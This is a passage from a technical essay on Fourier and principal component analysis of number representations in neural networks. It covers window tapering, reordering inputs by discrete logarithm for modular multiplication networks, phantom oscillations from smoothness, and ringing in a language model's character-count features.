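Adding a straight line that rises by R over the table produces a wave of amplitude roughly R/(πk) in bin k when no taper is used. The Hann window reduces this amplitude to roughly R/(πk(k² − 1)) for bins from 2 upwards, so at bin 36 the trend is about 1,300 times smaller.

Suppose R is 20 times the wave's amplitude. Without a taper, the trend adds to the wave in one of the two bins nearest the wave's frequency and can partly cancel it in the other. Depending on the wave's phase, the taller bin has between 66% and 82% of the correct height, and the other can fall to 45%. With the Hann window, both stay at 85%. Suppose the signal also contains a wave of period 5, a twentieth as strong as the first. Without a taper, the trend contributes about twice as much to that wave's bin as the wave itself does, but its contribution is negligible with the Hann window.

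The taper is much less useful against a trend in the lowest bins. In bin 1, the line still produces a false wave of amplitude 0.24R, compared with 0.32R without the taper. A constant is worse, because the taper gives a column with an average of μ a false wave of amplitude μ in bin 1. The analyst therefore has to remove the mean and the trend before applying the window.

Harris tested how well windows reveal a weak wave near a strong one. The strong wave was at bin 10 and the weak one, with a hundredth of its amplitude, was at bin 16. Both were visible with the rectangular window. When Harris moved the strong wave to bin 10.5, its leakage completely hid the weak one. The Hann window made the weak peak visible again, but the dip between the two peaks was only about 30% deep, which Harris considered a marginal detection. The exact Blackman window, which adds a second cosine to the Hann formula,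 produced the deepest dip, about 94%. Harris preferred the Kaiser–Bessel window, which has an adjustable width and produced a dip almost as deep.

Using a window matters much less for a single wave in noise. For example, GPT-J's parity peak disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers instead of 360. A Hann window would raise the peak from 64% to 85% of its full height, but it would also raise the noise, so the peak would gain only about 9% relative to a flat background. Dropping one of the 361 numbers restores the full height without widening the peak. When the period is known, as it usually is for decimal patterns, choosing a range that contains a whole number of periods is better than applying a window.

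### Two close periods, and the numbers at the ends

Over 100 numbers, a wave of period 10 completes 10 cycles and a wave of period 9 completes about 11.1. The next table gives the total power in each bin when the two waves are equally strong and their phases vary from column to column. Power is a percentage of that of a single wave that completes a whole number of cycles.

| Bin | Period | Rectangular | Hann |
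|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 101% | 117% |
| 11 | 9.1 | 96% | 123% |
| 12 | 8.3 | 1.5% | 34% |

With the rectangular window, the two waves produce two tall bins with almost nothing around them. The plain DFT has no bin between these two, so it cannot show a dip. Adding zeros to sample the curve more finely reveals a dip of more than a third in the total power. With the Hann window, the finer curve has a single hump that peaks between the two waves.

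Even with the rectangular window, whether the two waves separate in an individual column depends on their phases. If they are in step at the middle of the range, they merge into one peak. By Harris's criterion, two equal waves can be reliably separated if they are at least as far apart as the width of the main lobe at half height, which is 1.21 bins for the rectangular window and 2 for the Hann window. Periods 9 and 10 are N/90 bins apart, so separating them reliably requires about 109 numbers with the rectangular window and 180 with the Hann window.

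A taper also changes how much each number contributes to the spectrum. In a table of 0 to 999, the numbers below 100 make up a tenth of the rows but receive only 0.6% of the total Hann weight, so a pattern present only among them would almost vanish. The spectrum is in effect that of the three-digit numbers. This may be what the analyst wants, given the jump at 100 in GPT-J, but selecting those rows explicitly would be clearer.

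Multitaper estimation, which Thomson introduced in 1982, recovers some of the lost information by applying several windows to the same data. The analyst chooses how far the spectrum may blur, then calculates the set of windows that leak least beyond that band. Some of these windows emphasize parts of the range that others downweight. Averaging the power from a separate transform for each window smooths the random background. In an example from Kovach and Gander, a band of one bin on either side allows only one window, and a band of ten bins allows 19. With four bins on either side there are seven windows, and over 1,000 numbers the peak for period 10 would spread over periods from 9.6 to 10.4. The method usually adds little for number tables, because analysts already combine hundreds or thousands of columns and the peaks of interest are one bin wide. It is better suited to estimating the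 smooth background around a peak.

### The case against tapering a full cycle

In modular addition, the last row of the table is adjacent to the first, so there is no edge to smooth, and applying a Hann window creates one. At p = 113, the window gives the vector for 0 a weight of zero and the vectors for 1 and 112 a weight of 0.0008, while the vectors for 56 and 57 have weights close to 1. The vectors for the 23 numbers within 11 steps of 0 all have weights below 0.1.

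Because the numbers 0 to 112 are in circular order, the table can start at any of them. An analyst could start at 57, continue to 112 and finish with 0 to 56, and every number would keep its neighbours. The choice of starting point can change the heights in the spectrum if the analyst applies a taper, but otherwise it changes only the phases.

Take a column with two equally strong cosines at the key frequencies 41 and 42, both at their maximum in row 0. The Hann formula gives bins 40, 41, 42 and 43 the same height, half that of the original peaks, so two clean frequencies become a plateau of four. If the table starts at 57 instead, the two waves are almost exactly out of step in the first row. Bins 41 and 42 then reach one and a half times the original height, three times as high as before. (Adding up the power over all columns reduces this effect if the two waves point in different directions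 in the network's vector space.)

Relabelling causes a similar problem. If the numbers are listed in steps of 35, for example, no two key frequencies are adjacent, so the same window no longer mixes them. The effect is even larger for features that are not waves. A column with a single spike at 0 disappears from the tapered spectrum, while the same spike at 56 keeps nearly all its strength.

An edge can also be a real part of a network. Tomen and van Gemert (2021), in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*, studied the small filters that image-recognition networks slide across a picture. These filters end abruptly, so they respond to frequencies outside their intended range. Multiplying the filters by a Hamming window during training improved accuracy on several image tasks. The side lobes of an ordinary filter are therefore part of what the network computes, and tapering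 the filter before taking its Fourier transform would hide them.

### Published spectra and a rule for tapering

The main spectra of number representations appear to be untapered. Fu and colleagues write their DFT without weights and say that it follows Zhou and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies with a non-negligible norm in the network at p = 113, which rules out a Hann window. A Hann window would have produced neighbours at half the height of isolated key frequencies such as 14 and 35. The sensitivity of GPT-J's parity peak to one extra row suggests that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not taper either, since that row would have lowered a Hann-windowed peak by only 15%.

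These choices suit the data because each range holds whole cycles of the main waves under study. A taper would also change the meaning of the identity Fu and colleagues prove, which relates spectral power to the variance of the remainder classes' average vectors. With a Hann window, those averages would give the most weight to numbers near 500.

An analyst should use no taper on a full modular cycle, or on a range that fits the periods under study once the trend has been removed. A taper is worth using when the periods are unknown or cannot all fit, and a strong wave or a remaining trend may hide a weak peak several bins away. The write-up should name the window and the scaling.

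For an exploratory spectrum of a language model, it is best to report both the tapered and untapered versions. If a weak peak far from any strong one appears only after tapering, leakage was probably hiding it. If broad slopes around a peak shrink, they were mostly leakage. If two neighbouring peaks merge, the taper has removed the resolution needed to separate them, so the merger is not evidence of a single wave. If a peak disappears, it may have come from the ends of the range, and the analyst can check this by transforming those rows separately.

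## How the ordering of the inputs decides what looks periodic

A Fourier transform finds only patterns that repeat along the order in which the rows are listed, and a network trained on modular arithmetic never receives that order. Its input for the number 47 is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for 47, and the position serves only to look up a row of the embedding table. If someone renamed all the tokens consistently before training, the network would learn just as well. (The order in which training presents the examples is a separate matter.)

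Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) note in *Grokking* that, for a prime p, a network cannot distinguish multiplication of nonzero numbers mod p from addition mod p − 1, because renaming the symbols turns each task into the other. Their networks needed about the same share of examples to learn division mod 97 as subtraction mod 97. Listing the rows of a multiplication network in counting order is therefore equivalent to listing the rows of an addition network in a scrambled order.

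### The discrete logarithm

The discrete logarithm unscrambles them. Take the powers of 3 modulo 7:

| Exponent t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^t mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Every nonzero number appears once, and the next power, 3⁶, is 1 again. A number whose powers include all the others is a primitive root. 2 is not a primitive root, since its powers modulo 7 are only 1, 2 and 4. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in the table, so log 4 = 4 and log 5 = 5.

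Multiplying numbers modulo p adds their logarithms modulo p − 1. For 4 × 5 with p = 7, the logarithms add up to 9, which is 3 mod 6, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This matches the direct calculation, since 20 mod 7 is 6. The number 0 has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

To analyze a multiplication network, one lists the rows in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and applies the ordinary DFT. Using a different primitive root changes the order, which moves the peaks to other bins but leaves their heights unchanged, as relabelling an addition table does.

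### Four frequencies in a multiplication network

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on a·b mod 113 for the numbers 1 to 112, keeping the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues and changing only the task. The network was trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs, memorized them within about 500 passes and generalized suddenly between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then computed the same measurements with the inputs in counting order and in logarithm order, using 3 as the primitive root.

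| Measurement | Counting order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its top frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates from row to row when the rows are in logarithm order, so it separates squares mod 113 from non-squares.

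Nguyen concludes that the network works like the addition network, with logarithms in place of the numbers. If α, β and γ are the logarithms of a, b and a candidate answer c, the score for c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112) over the four key frequencies. The evidence is the structure of the embedding and the neurons. Nguyen reports no experiment that removes a frequency from the running network.

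The paper presents its result as a correction of two earlier studies, but the correction applies to only one of them. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, used counting order at p = 97 and reported that multiplication uses all frequencies equally. But Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had already put the weights into logarithm order before applying the DFT. They wrote down weights that solve multiplication, in which each neuron is a single wave in that order. Together the neurons can cover many frequencies, which may be the source of the misunderstanding. They then trained a network with 500 neurons at p = 97 and found that its neurons also became periodic in logarithm order.

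Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used the same reordering at p = 61 on neural networks and on kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They computed a matrix showing which combinations of inputs affect the output most. For addition, the matrix had diagonal stripes, meaning its entries depended only on the difference between two numbers. For multiplication, they saw no obvious pattern until they reordered the rows and columns by logarithm, which revealed the stripes. Nguyen adds a transformer with ReLU neurons and a direct comparison of the two orders.

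### Why one wave looks like all of them

A wave in logarithm order has the same height at every nonzero frequency in counting order, and a short calculation proves it. Write the wave as

χ(n) = e^(2πim·log(n)/(p − 1)), with χ(0) = 0,

where m is its frequency, a whole number from 1 to p − 2. Mathematicians call χ a multiplicative character, because χ(ab) = χ(a)·χ(b). Its DFT in counting order is

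X(k) = Σ χ(n)·e^(−2πikn/p), with the sum running over n = 1, …, p − 1.

For any k other than 0, let r = kn mod p. As n runs through the nonzero numbers, r runs through the same numbers in another order. Since χ(r) = χ(k)·χ(n), each χ(n) can be replaced by χ(r)/χ(k), which gives

X(k) = X(1)/χ(k).

*Quantum Algorithms for some Hidden Shift Problems* states this formula in an equivalent form. For nonzero k, the factor χ(k) has magnitude 1, so every X(k) has the same magnitude as X(1), which is called a Gauss sum. Bin 0 is empty because the wave averages to zero, so the other p − 1 bins share the total power of p(p − 1) equally. Each therefore has power p and height √p.

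At p = 113, a wave that has a height of 112 in one frequency bin when the inputs are in logarithm order has a height of about 10.6 in each of the 112 nonzero-frequency bins when they are in counting order. The modulo 7 example can be checked by hand. The column that is 1 for squares and −1 for other nonzero numbers reads 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 in logarithm order, a single wave of period 2. In counting order, starting from 0, it reads 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and all six nonzero-frequency bins have a height of √7, or about 2.65.

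The same result follows without the algebra. Multiplying every number by the same factor shifts the logarithm order by a fixed number of places, which changes only the phase of the wave. In counting order, the same multiplication moves each frequency's power to a different bin. Since a phase change doesn't affect power, the spectrum must stay the same under every such move, which is possible only if it is flat.

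Logarithm order can also make a periodic signal look non-periodic. When a wave from an addition network is listed in this order without the row for 0, its Fourier transform has height √p in every bin except bin 0, where the height is 1. If Nanda and colleagues had used logarithm order, their network would have appeared to use every frequency.

The result is exact for a complex wave, but a network's columns contain real numbers. The power of a single cosine column varies from bin to bin in counting order. The total power across all columns is flat if the cosine and sine parts of each frequency form a circle, and somewhat uneven if they form an ellipse. Nguyen's value of 0.071 is about what one would expect from a few slightly imperfect circles.

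The dense spectrum is correct, since all those components are needed to rebuild the table in counting order. But no column repeats in that order, so none of the components corresponds to a cycle there, and it is a mistake to conclude that the network uses a complicated method with dozens of frequencies.

### 112 rows or 113

Nguyen's counting-order transform covers the 112 rows from 1 to 112, so its waves have period 112/k, which differs slightly from the 113/k that fits addition mod 113. The Gauss sum result also requires 113 rows, including one for the number 0, so with 112 rows the heights are no longer exactly equal. In the modulo 7 example, leaving out the row for 0 changes the heights in bins 1, 2 and 3 from 2.65 each to 2, 3.46 and 2.

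The mismatch does not affect the conclusion. If the network contained an ordinary wave with k cycles over 113 numbers, the wave would complete k − k/113 cycles over 112 rows, which is less than half a cycle short of a whole number for every k up to 56. The nearest bin would keep at least 64% of the wave's amplitude, so a few strong waves would still stand out. A transform over 113 rows, with the mean subtracted and a zero in the row for 0, would have been a cleaner comparison.

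### Clues in the dense spectrum

Furuta and colleagues also reported that cosines were stronger than sines in their multiplication network. A possible reason is that the network's strongest frequencies in logarithm order were mostly even. The number −1, which is 96 when p = 97, has a logarithm of exactly half the cycle, because its square is 1. Replacing n by −n therefore shifts the logarithm by half a cycle, which leaves waves of even frequency unchanged and reverses the sign of those with odd frequency. In counting order, a column that is unchanged by this replacement contains only cosines, and one that changes sign contains only sines.

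The row for 0 is another possible cause. Furuta and colleagues included it, and an unusual vector in that row acts as a spike at n = 0, which adds the same amount to every cosine and nothing to any sine. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because the example code printed with the paper appears to swap the labels for sine and cosine. If the plots came from that code, sines were stronger, which would point to odd frequencies and rule out the row for 0 as the cause. Transforming the same weights in logarithm order would settle the question.

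Another of their experiments fits the logarithm explanation better than a separate algorithm. They trained a network on one operation, froze part of it, and trained the rest on another operation. Freezing everything except the embedding and the output weights made learning faster, both from addition to multiplication and from multiplication to addition. Freezing only the embedding made learning harder. One would expect this if both tasks use the same calculation with angles but assign the angles to numbers in different orders.

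By contrast, the network learned both tasks with a frozen random embedding. 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can map them to any arrangement the task requires. An embedding made of a few waves spans far fewer dimensions, so the next layer cannot do this.

### Tasks that need a different arrangement

Logarithm order works for a·b but not for closely related expressions such as ab + a + b. Furuta and colleagues trained a network on this expression and again saw all frequencies in counting order. The expression equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so its natural order lists each number n by the logarithm of n + 1. Ordering by the logarithm of n would not help, because a single wave in the shifted order has height √p at almost every frequency in that order as well. Someone who tried only counting order and logarithm order would find two dense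 spectra and could easily conclude that the network has no simple structure.

With a composite modulus, no single logarithm covers all the numbers. Modulo 15, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*. Among 3, 6, 9 and 12, which all have greatest common divisor 3 with 15, multiplication can be undone, and 6 plays the role of 1. The powers of 3, starting with 6 as the zeroth power, include all four numbers and give the order 6, 3, 9, 12.

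They trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11) and took the Fourier transform of each group's embeddings separately. Some groups need two or more logarithms, so they need a multidimensional transform. The last column below shows the share that the same number of frequencies would have in a flat spectrum.

| Common divisor with 165 | Key frequencies | Share of power | Share if flat |
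|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| 11 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 57% |
| 15 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 44% |

The evidence is strong for the large groups and modest for the small ones, where a few frequencies would contain much of the power anyway. Chen and colleagues also found that each group occupies fewer dimensions than equally large random sets of numbers. That supports the division into groups but does not test the order within them. They describe their evidence as only correlational.

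For some tasks, no ordering of the rows makes the DFT's waves match the task's natural patterns. Wang and colleagues studied XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and gives 1 where the digits differ. Its natural patterns are the 64 patterns of the Hadamard basis. Each takes only the values 1 and −1, depending on whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. In a 64-row DFT, only the constant and the wave of period 2 are limited to these values, so reordering the rows cannot turn one basis into the other.

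Power and colleagues trained networks on a rule that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. The networks learned the rule, although x has to work for both division and subtraction. An embedding that contains waves for both operations would show peaks in either ordering of the inputs, on top of a flat background from the waves that match the other ordering.

Even an appropriate basis may not show which algorithm a network uses. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks compose the elements of any finite group by representing them as matrices, and supported this by removing components from trained networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiments on permutations of five and six objects, but instead explained the networks by cosets, the equal-sized sets into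 which a smaller group divides a larger one. Both descriptions come from the mathematics of the same task, so a good fit to one does not exclude the other.

### When a search for order finds too much

Nguyen generally advises matching the basis to the algebra of the task. The analyst then has to guess what the network has learned before looking. This can be criticized as assuming the answer, but the guess can turn out to be wrong. Doshi and colleagues also applied logarithm order to the untrained weights and found that the neurons were periodic only after training, so the reordering did not create the pattern.

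The more serious danger is trying many orders and reporting the best. If someone rearranges a column of normally distributed random noise so that its values rise once and fall once over the table, the result looks much like one cycle of a wave, and a single frequency accounts for about 90% of its variance. That would pass Nguyen's 85% threshold for a neuron tuned to one frequency.

It is much harder to find one order that makes many columns look periodic. Sorting the rows to suit the first column leaves the others random. It is therefore impressive that a single order simplified 496 of the 512 neurons. Trying different primitive roots could not have improved the result, because all 48 primitive roots of 113 produce the same peak heights.

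The best protection against ordering artifacts is to choose the basis before looking at the weights. For XOR, Wang and colleagues first predicted the Hadamard basis from the training data, using the same calculation that had given them Fourier waves for addition. They then found neurons growing into single Hadamard patterns during training.

A comparison with random orders shows how much sparsity the method finds by chance. Nguyen does not report one, but its result can be roughly estimated. The four key frequencies consist of seven waves, because frequency 56 has no sine part. If the seven are equally strong, a random order should give a Gini coefficient of about 0.1, far below 0.579. An analyst who has tried twenty orders on the real table should also try twenty on each shuffled table and keep the best, so that every table gets the same number of tries.

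Some measurements avoid the problem because they do not depend on the order of the inputs. Nguyen found that the embedding has an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112, meaning that about ten directions account for most of its variation. This rank is close to the seven that four clean frequencies require, and reordering the rows would not change it. Mallinar and colleagues tracked training by comparing the current feature matrix with the final one, which also requires no reordering.

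Mallinar and colleagues also tested the order by building it into the inputs, mixing the one-hot vectors with a random matrix that had the striped structure, arranged by logarithm for multiplication. Networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached full accuracy within several hundred passes, while those with ordinary inputs had not after 3,000. The logarithm order therefore affects how easily a network learns the task as well as how its weights look afterwards.

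Repeating the analysis on new networks is a further check, because an order chosen to suit one set of weights should fail on another. Nguyen did this for ten primes from 59 to 113 and found four to seven key frequencies each time. At p = 113, about 80% of the random seeds gave the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients between 0.45 and 0.61. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is hard to reconcile with the other 20%, and does not say whether those networks failed to learn multiplication or learned it in another way. If they did learn it, their weights may be periodic under an ordering that nobody has tried.

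## Waves produced by principal component analysis

Researchers often reduce a table of vectors to a few columns before taking a Fourier transform, or plot the reduced table without taking one. They usually reduce it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Projecting all N vectors onto one such direction gives a column of N scores, called a principal component.

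PCA ignores the order of the rows, but it still produces waves from almost any table in which nearby numbers have similar vectors, whether or not anything repeats. Scores that rise and fall like a wave along the number line therefore do not prove that the network contains a cycle.

### Why similarity by distance gives waves

Subtract the average vector from every row, and let S(m, n) be the dot product of the vectors for m and n, which measures their similarity. The scores u(n) of each component solve

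Σ S(m, n)·u(n) = λ·u(m), with the sum running over all n,

where λ is proportional to the variance that the component explains.

Suppose that the numbers lie on a ring of N places and that similarity depends only on how far apart two numbers are, so S(m, n) = C(m − n). Inserting a wave with k cycles gives

Σ C(m − n)·e^(2πikn/N) = e^(2πikm/N) · Σ C(d)·e^(−2πikd/N).

The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is a solution for every function C. Because C(d) = C(−d), the constant is

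λ(k) = Σ C(d)·cos(2πkd/N),

which is the same for the sine and the cosine. The components therefore come in pairs that explain equal variance, and plotting one member of a pair against the other gives a circle. The data determine how strong each frequency is, but they have no influence on the shape of the waves.

Konstantin (2012), a blogger, drew 50 random values, repeated each one five times to make a row of 250, and produced 1,000 copies of the row, each circularly shifted by a random amount. The leading principal components were sines and cosines, although the original row had no cycle, because the random shifts had made the similarity between two positions depend only on the distance between them.

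On an interval without wrap-around, such as 0 to 99, the same reasoning holds except near the ends, where a number has neighbours on only one side. The components are still close to sines and cosines, but the two ends no longer have to join, so a component can also end on a half cycle. Each component has a different frequency. The first completes about half a cycle over the range, the second about one, and the third about one and a half.

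Half a cycle of a cosine is hard to tell from a straight line (their correlation is 0.993). Smoothness alone would therefore produce the nearly linear first component that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99.

Plots of these components look more meaningful than they are. With θ = πn/N, the first three components are cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ. Since cos 2θ = 2·cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that loops once around the origin. Adding the first component as a third axis stretches this loop into a turn of a helix, because that component falls steadily across the range. Plots of one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous curves.

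### Phantom oscillations and random walks

Geneticists encountered this problem early. Populations that live close together tend to have similar genes. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes how this similarity creates periodic shapes on maps of principal components, which readers can mistake for traces of particular migrations. Its correction combines PCA with a model of how similarity falls with distance.

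In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn named the effect "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Shinn traces these oscillations to noise, smoothness over time or space, and small shifts between observations. They are recognizable because each component has its own frequency and the lowest frequencies explain the most variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) compare PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter, which keeps only slow changes. Very different signals can look alike after such filtering, so very different datasets can have nearly the same components.

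Small shifts produce waves for a reason that a short expansion makes clear. If every observation is the same hump f(t), displaced by a small amount s, then

f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s·f′(t) + ½s²·f″(t).

Subtracting the average leaves mostly multiples of f′, which has one positive and one negative lobe, so it resembles a single cycle. The next component resembles f″, which has three lobes. In a number table, columns that respond to slightly different ranges of numbers would have the same effect.

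Noise produces the waves if it accumulates from row to row, as in a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that component k of a long walk in many dimensions follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n the total number of steps. It explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves. Their proof approximates the walk by one that returns to its start, which would strictly give pairs of components with equal variance and whole numbers of cycles, but the half cycles in their formula are correct for an open walk. According to a comment on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard*, the effect persists in fewer dimensions because the first component's share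 tends to stay at 61% or above.

When noise is independent from row to row, its variance spreads evenly over the principal components, so no frequency dominates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks in which a force pulls the position back towards the centre. As the pull increases, successive positions become independent and the walk behaves like this noise.

Random walks are relevant because researchers use PCA to plot how a network's weights move during training. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Turning points in such plots are therefore weak evidence of a change in what the network is learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to networks' outputs at successive stages of training, and treats one trend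 in the results as meaningful only because it also appears in the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs.

### A helix in networks trained on nuclear data

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) faced this objection to their results in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons (up to 118) and neutrons (up to 178), with a learned embedding for each number. The first three principal components of the embeddings form a helix. A similar helix appeared when they replaced the measurements with values from a standard formula for binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart.

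Their first argument is that the network needs only a few components to work. They kept the leading components of a layer's activity, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network, which retained most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses the directions PCA found, but not that the waves matter, because an arrangement that is only smooth would pass the same test. In a random walk, for example, five components explain 89% of the variance, so a network given vectors reconstructed from those five would probably keep working.

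The second argument is that the components contain more structure than noise would produce. In one network, the third component separates even from odd proton numbers. This pattern has 59 cycles over 118 protons, the fastest alternation possible. If smoothness produced the components, the pattern would appear in the last one. The argument therefore succeeds for parity, which is physically plausible because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. It does not extend to the helix, which changes gradually from one number to the next.

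A comparison between tasks gives better support for the helix. Kitouni and colleagues saw it when networks predicted binding energy and never when they predicted only other quantities. If PCA would extract the wave from any trained embedding, the wave should not depend on the task. However, predicting binding energy may make the network arrange the numbers smoothly, and PCA may then produce waves from that smooth arrangement.

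They also fitted a helix to the embeddings. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened their downward arcs, so the predictions depend on the position of the embeddings along this curve. But they had chosen the part of the plot that looked most like a helix, so the good fit is weaker evidence for one. Counting the cycles in each component would be more informative, because a true helix with several turns needs two components with the same number of cycles, a quarter of a cycle out of step. Smoothness instead gives one component with one cycle and another with one and a half.

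The smooth arrangement is itself a finding about these networks. All of them fitted their training data extremely well, but those whose first component ordered the numbers more consistently made better predictions for unseen nuclei.

### Circles and curves from word co-occurrence

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, explains why nearby items have similar vectors in language models. The explanation starts from co-occurrence, which measures how often two words appear near each other compared with chance. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose components are the leading solutions of the PCA equation above, with co-occurrence in place of S. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the ring result applies and the months form a circle. Historical years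 don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve.

They found that co-occurrence in real text falls roughly exponentially with distance in time, which allows exact predictions for an interval. The table below compares an example in which similarity falls to 37% over half the range with a random walk.

| Component | Cycles, random walk | Share of variance | Cycles, exponential similarity | Share of variance |
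|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 2.02 | 6% |

The principal components of a random walk are almost the same as those of the exponential case, although the random walk has no meaning and the exponential case describes how people write about dates. An analyst could hardly tell from a plot of the components which process produced the data.

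The predicted curves closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a language model. Karkada and colleagues also deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", which is enough to locate the months in the year. In their model, the seasonal components grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 co-occurrence entries.

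The theory covers word-embedding methods, which give a word the same vector in every context. Language models adjust a word's vector to its context, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain this. Their example is the word "May", which joins the circle of months more clearly in later layers if the prompt shows that it means the month.

### Ringing in a character count

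Smoothness alone does not explain why a model would store a simple quantity as a curve with several bends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the first three formed a curve that resembled a helix.

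Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the counts get farther apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

They explain it with a simplified model in which the counts lie on a ring. To tell 150 counts apart, a network would ideally make each vector similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to the rest, but this takes about 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. For a very narrow peak, the similarity of two counts at distance d is then proportional to

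1 + 2·cos(2πd/150) + 2·cos(4πd/150) = sin(5πd/150) / sin(πd/150).

Similarity as a function of distance follows the Dirichlet kernel, the same function that describes leakage. It falls to zero at a distance of 30, reaches −25% of its maximum near 44 and rises to 20% at 75. The spacing of the ripples depends on the number of dimensions. With seven dimensions, the first zero moves from 30 to about 21, even though the counts are unchanged.

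The ringing is present in the similarities between the model's average vectors, so it is not just a by-product of the researchers' own PCA. Gurnee and colleagues also produced it without PCA by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels all others.

The model also uses this curve to decide where to break lines, since replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector for one count with that for another changed where it broke the line. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text, rotate the character-count curve to line up with the line-width curve. In the simplified model, shifting every count by s rotates each pair of waves by 2πks/150, much as the modular-addition network rotates its circles. So a model can store a quantity as waves and calculate by rotating them, even if the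 quantity never repeats.

Similar ripples occur in image-recognition networks. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds components with two and three cycles per full turn in InceptionV1's representation of curve orientation. These components are about a hundred times stronger than in two comparison cases, a single circle and a circle plus random noise, which rules out noise as the source. Smoothness remains a possible explanation because it also predicts ripples at two and three cycles.

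### Testing by frequency order and pairing

The formula for λ(k) leads to a test that separates smooth storage from a repeating pattern. If similarity is high for neighbours and falls with distance, λ(k) is large for slow waves and small for fast ones. The strongest components must then be the slowest. For a wave with k cycles on a ring, the average squared distance between neighbouring vectors, divided by their average squared length, is

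2 − 2·cos(2πk/N).

This ratio is close to 0 for a smooth arrangement and about 2 for vectors in random order. The next table shows it for modular addition with 113 numbers.

| Arrangement | Squared distance between neighbours |
|---|---|
| One cycle over 113 numbers | 0.003 |
| Vectors in random order | about 2 |
| The five key frequencies, equally strong | 2.79 |
| Frequency 42 alone | 3.38 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so its embeddings of consecutive numbers are farther apart than its embeddings of numbers picked at random. Smoothness over the integers cannot produce such embeddings.

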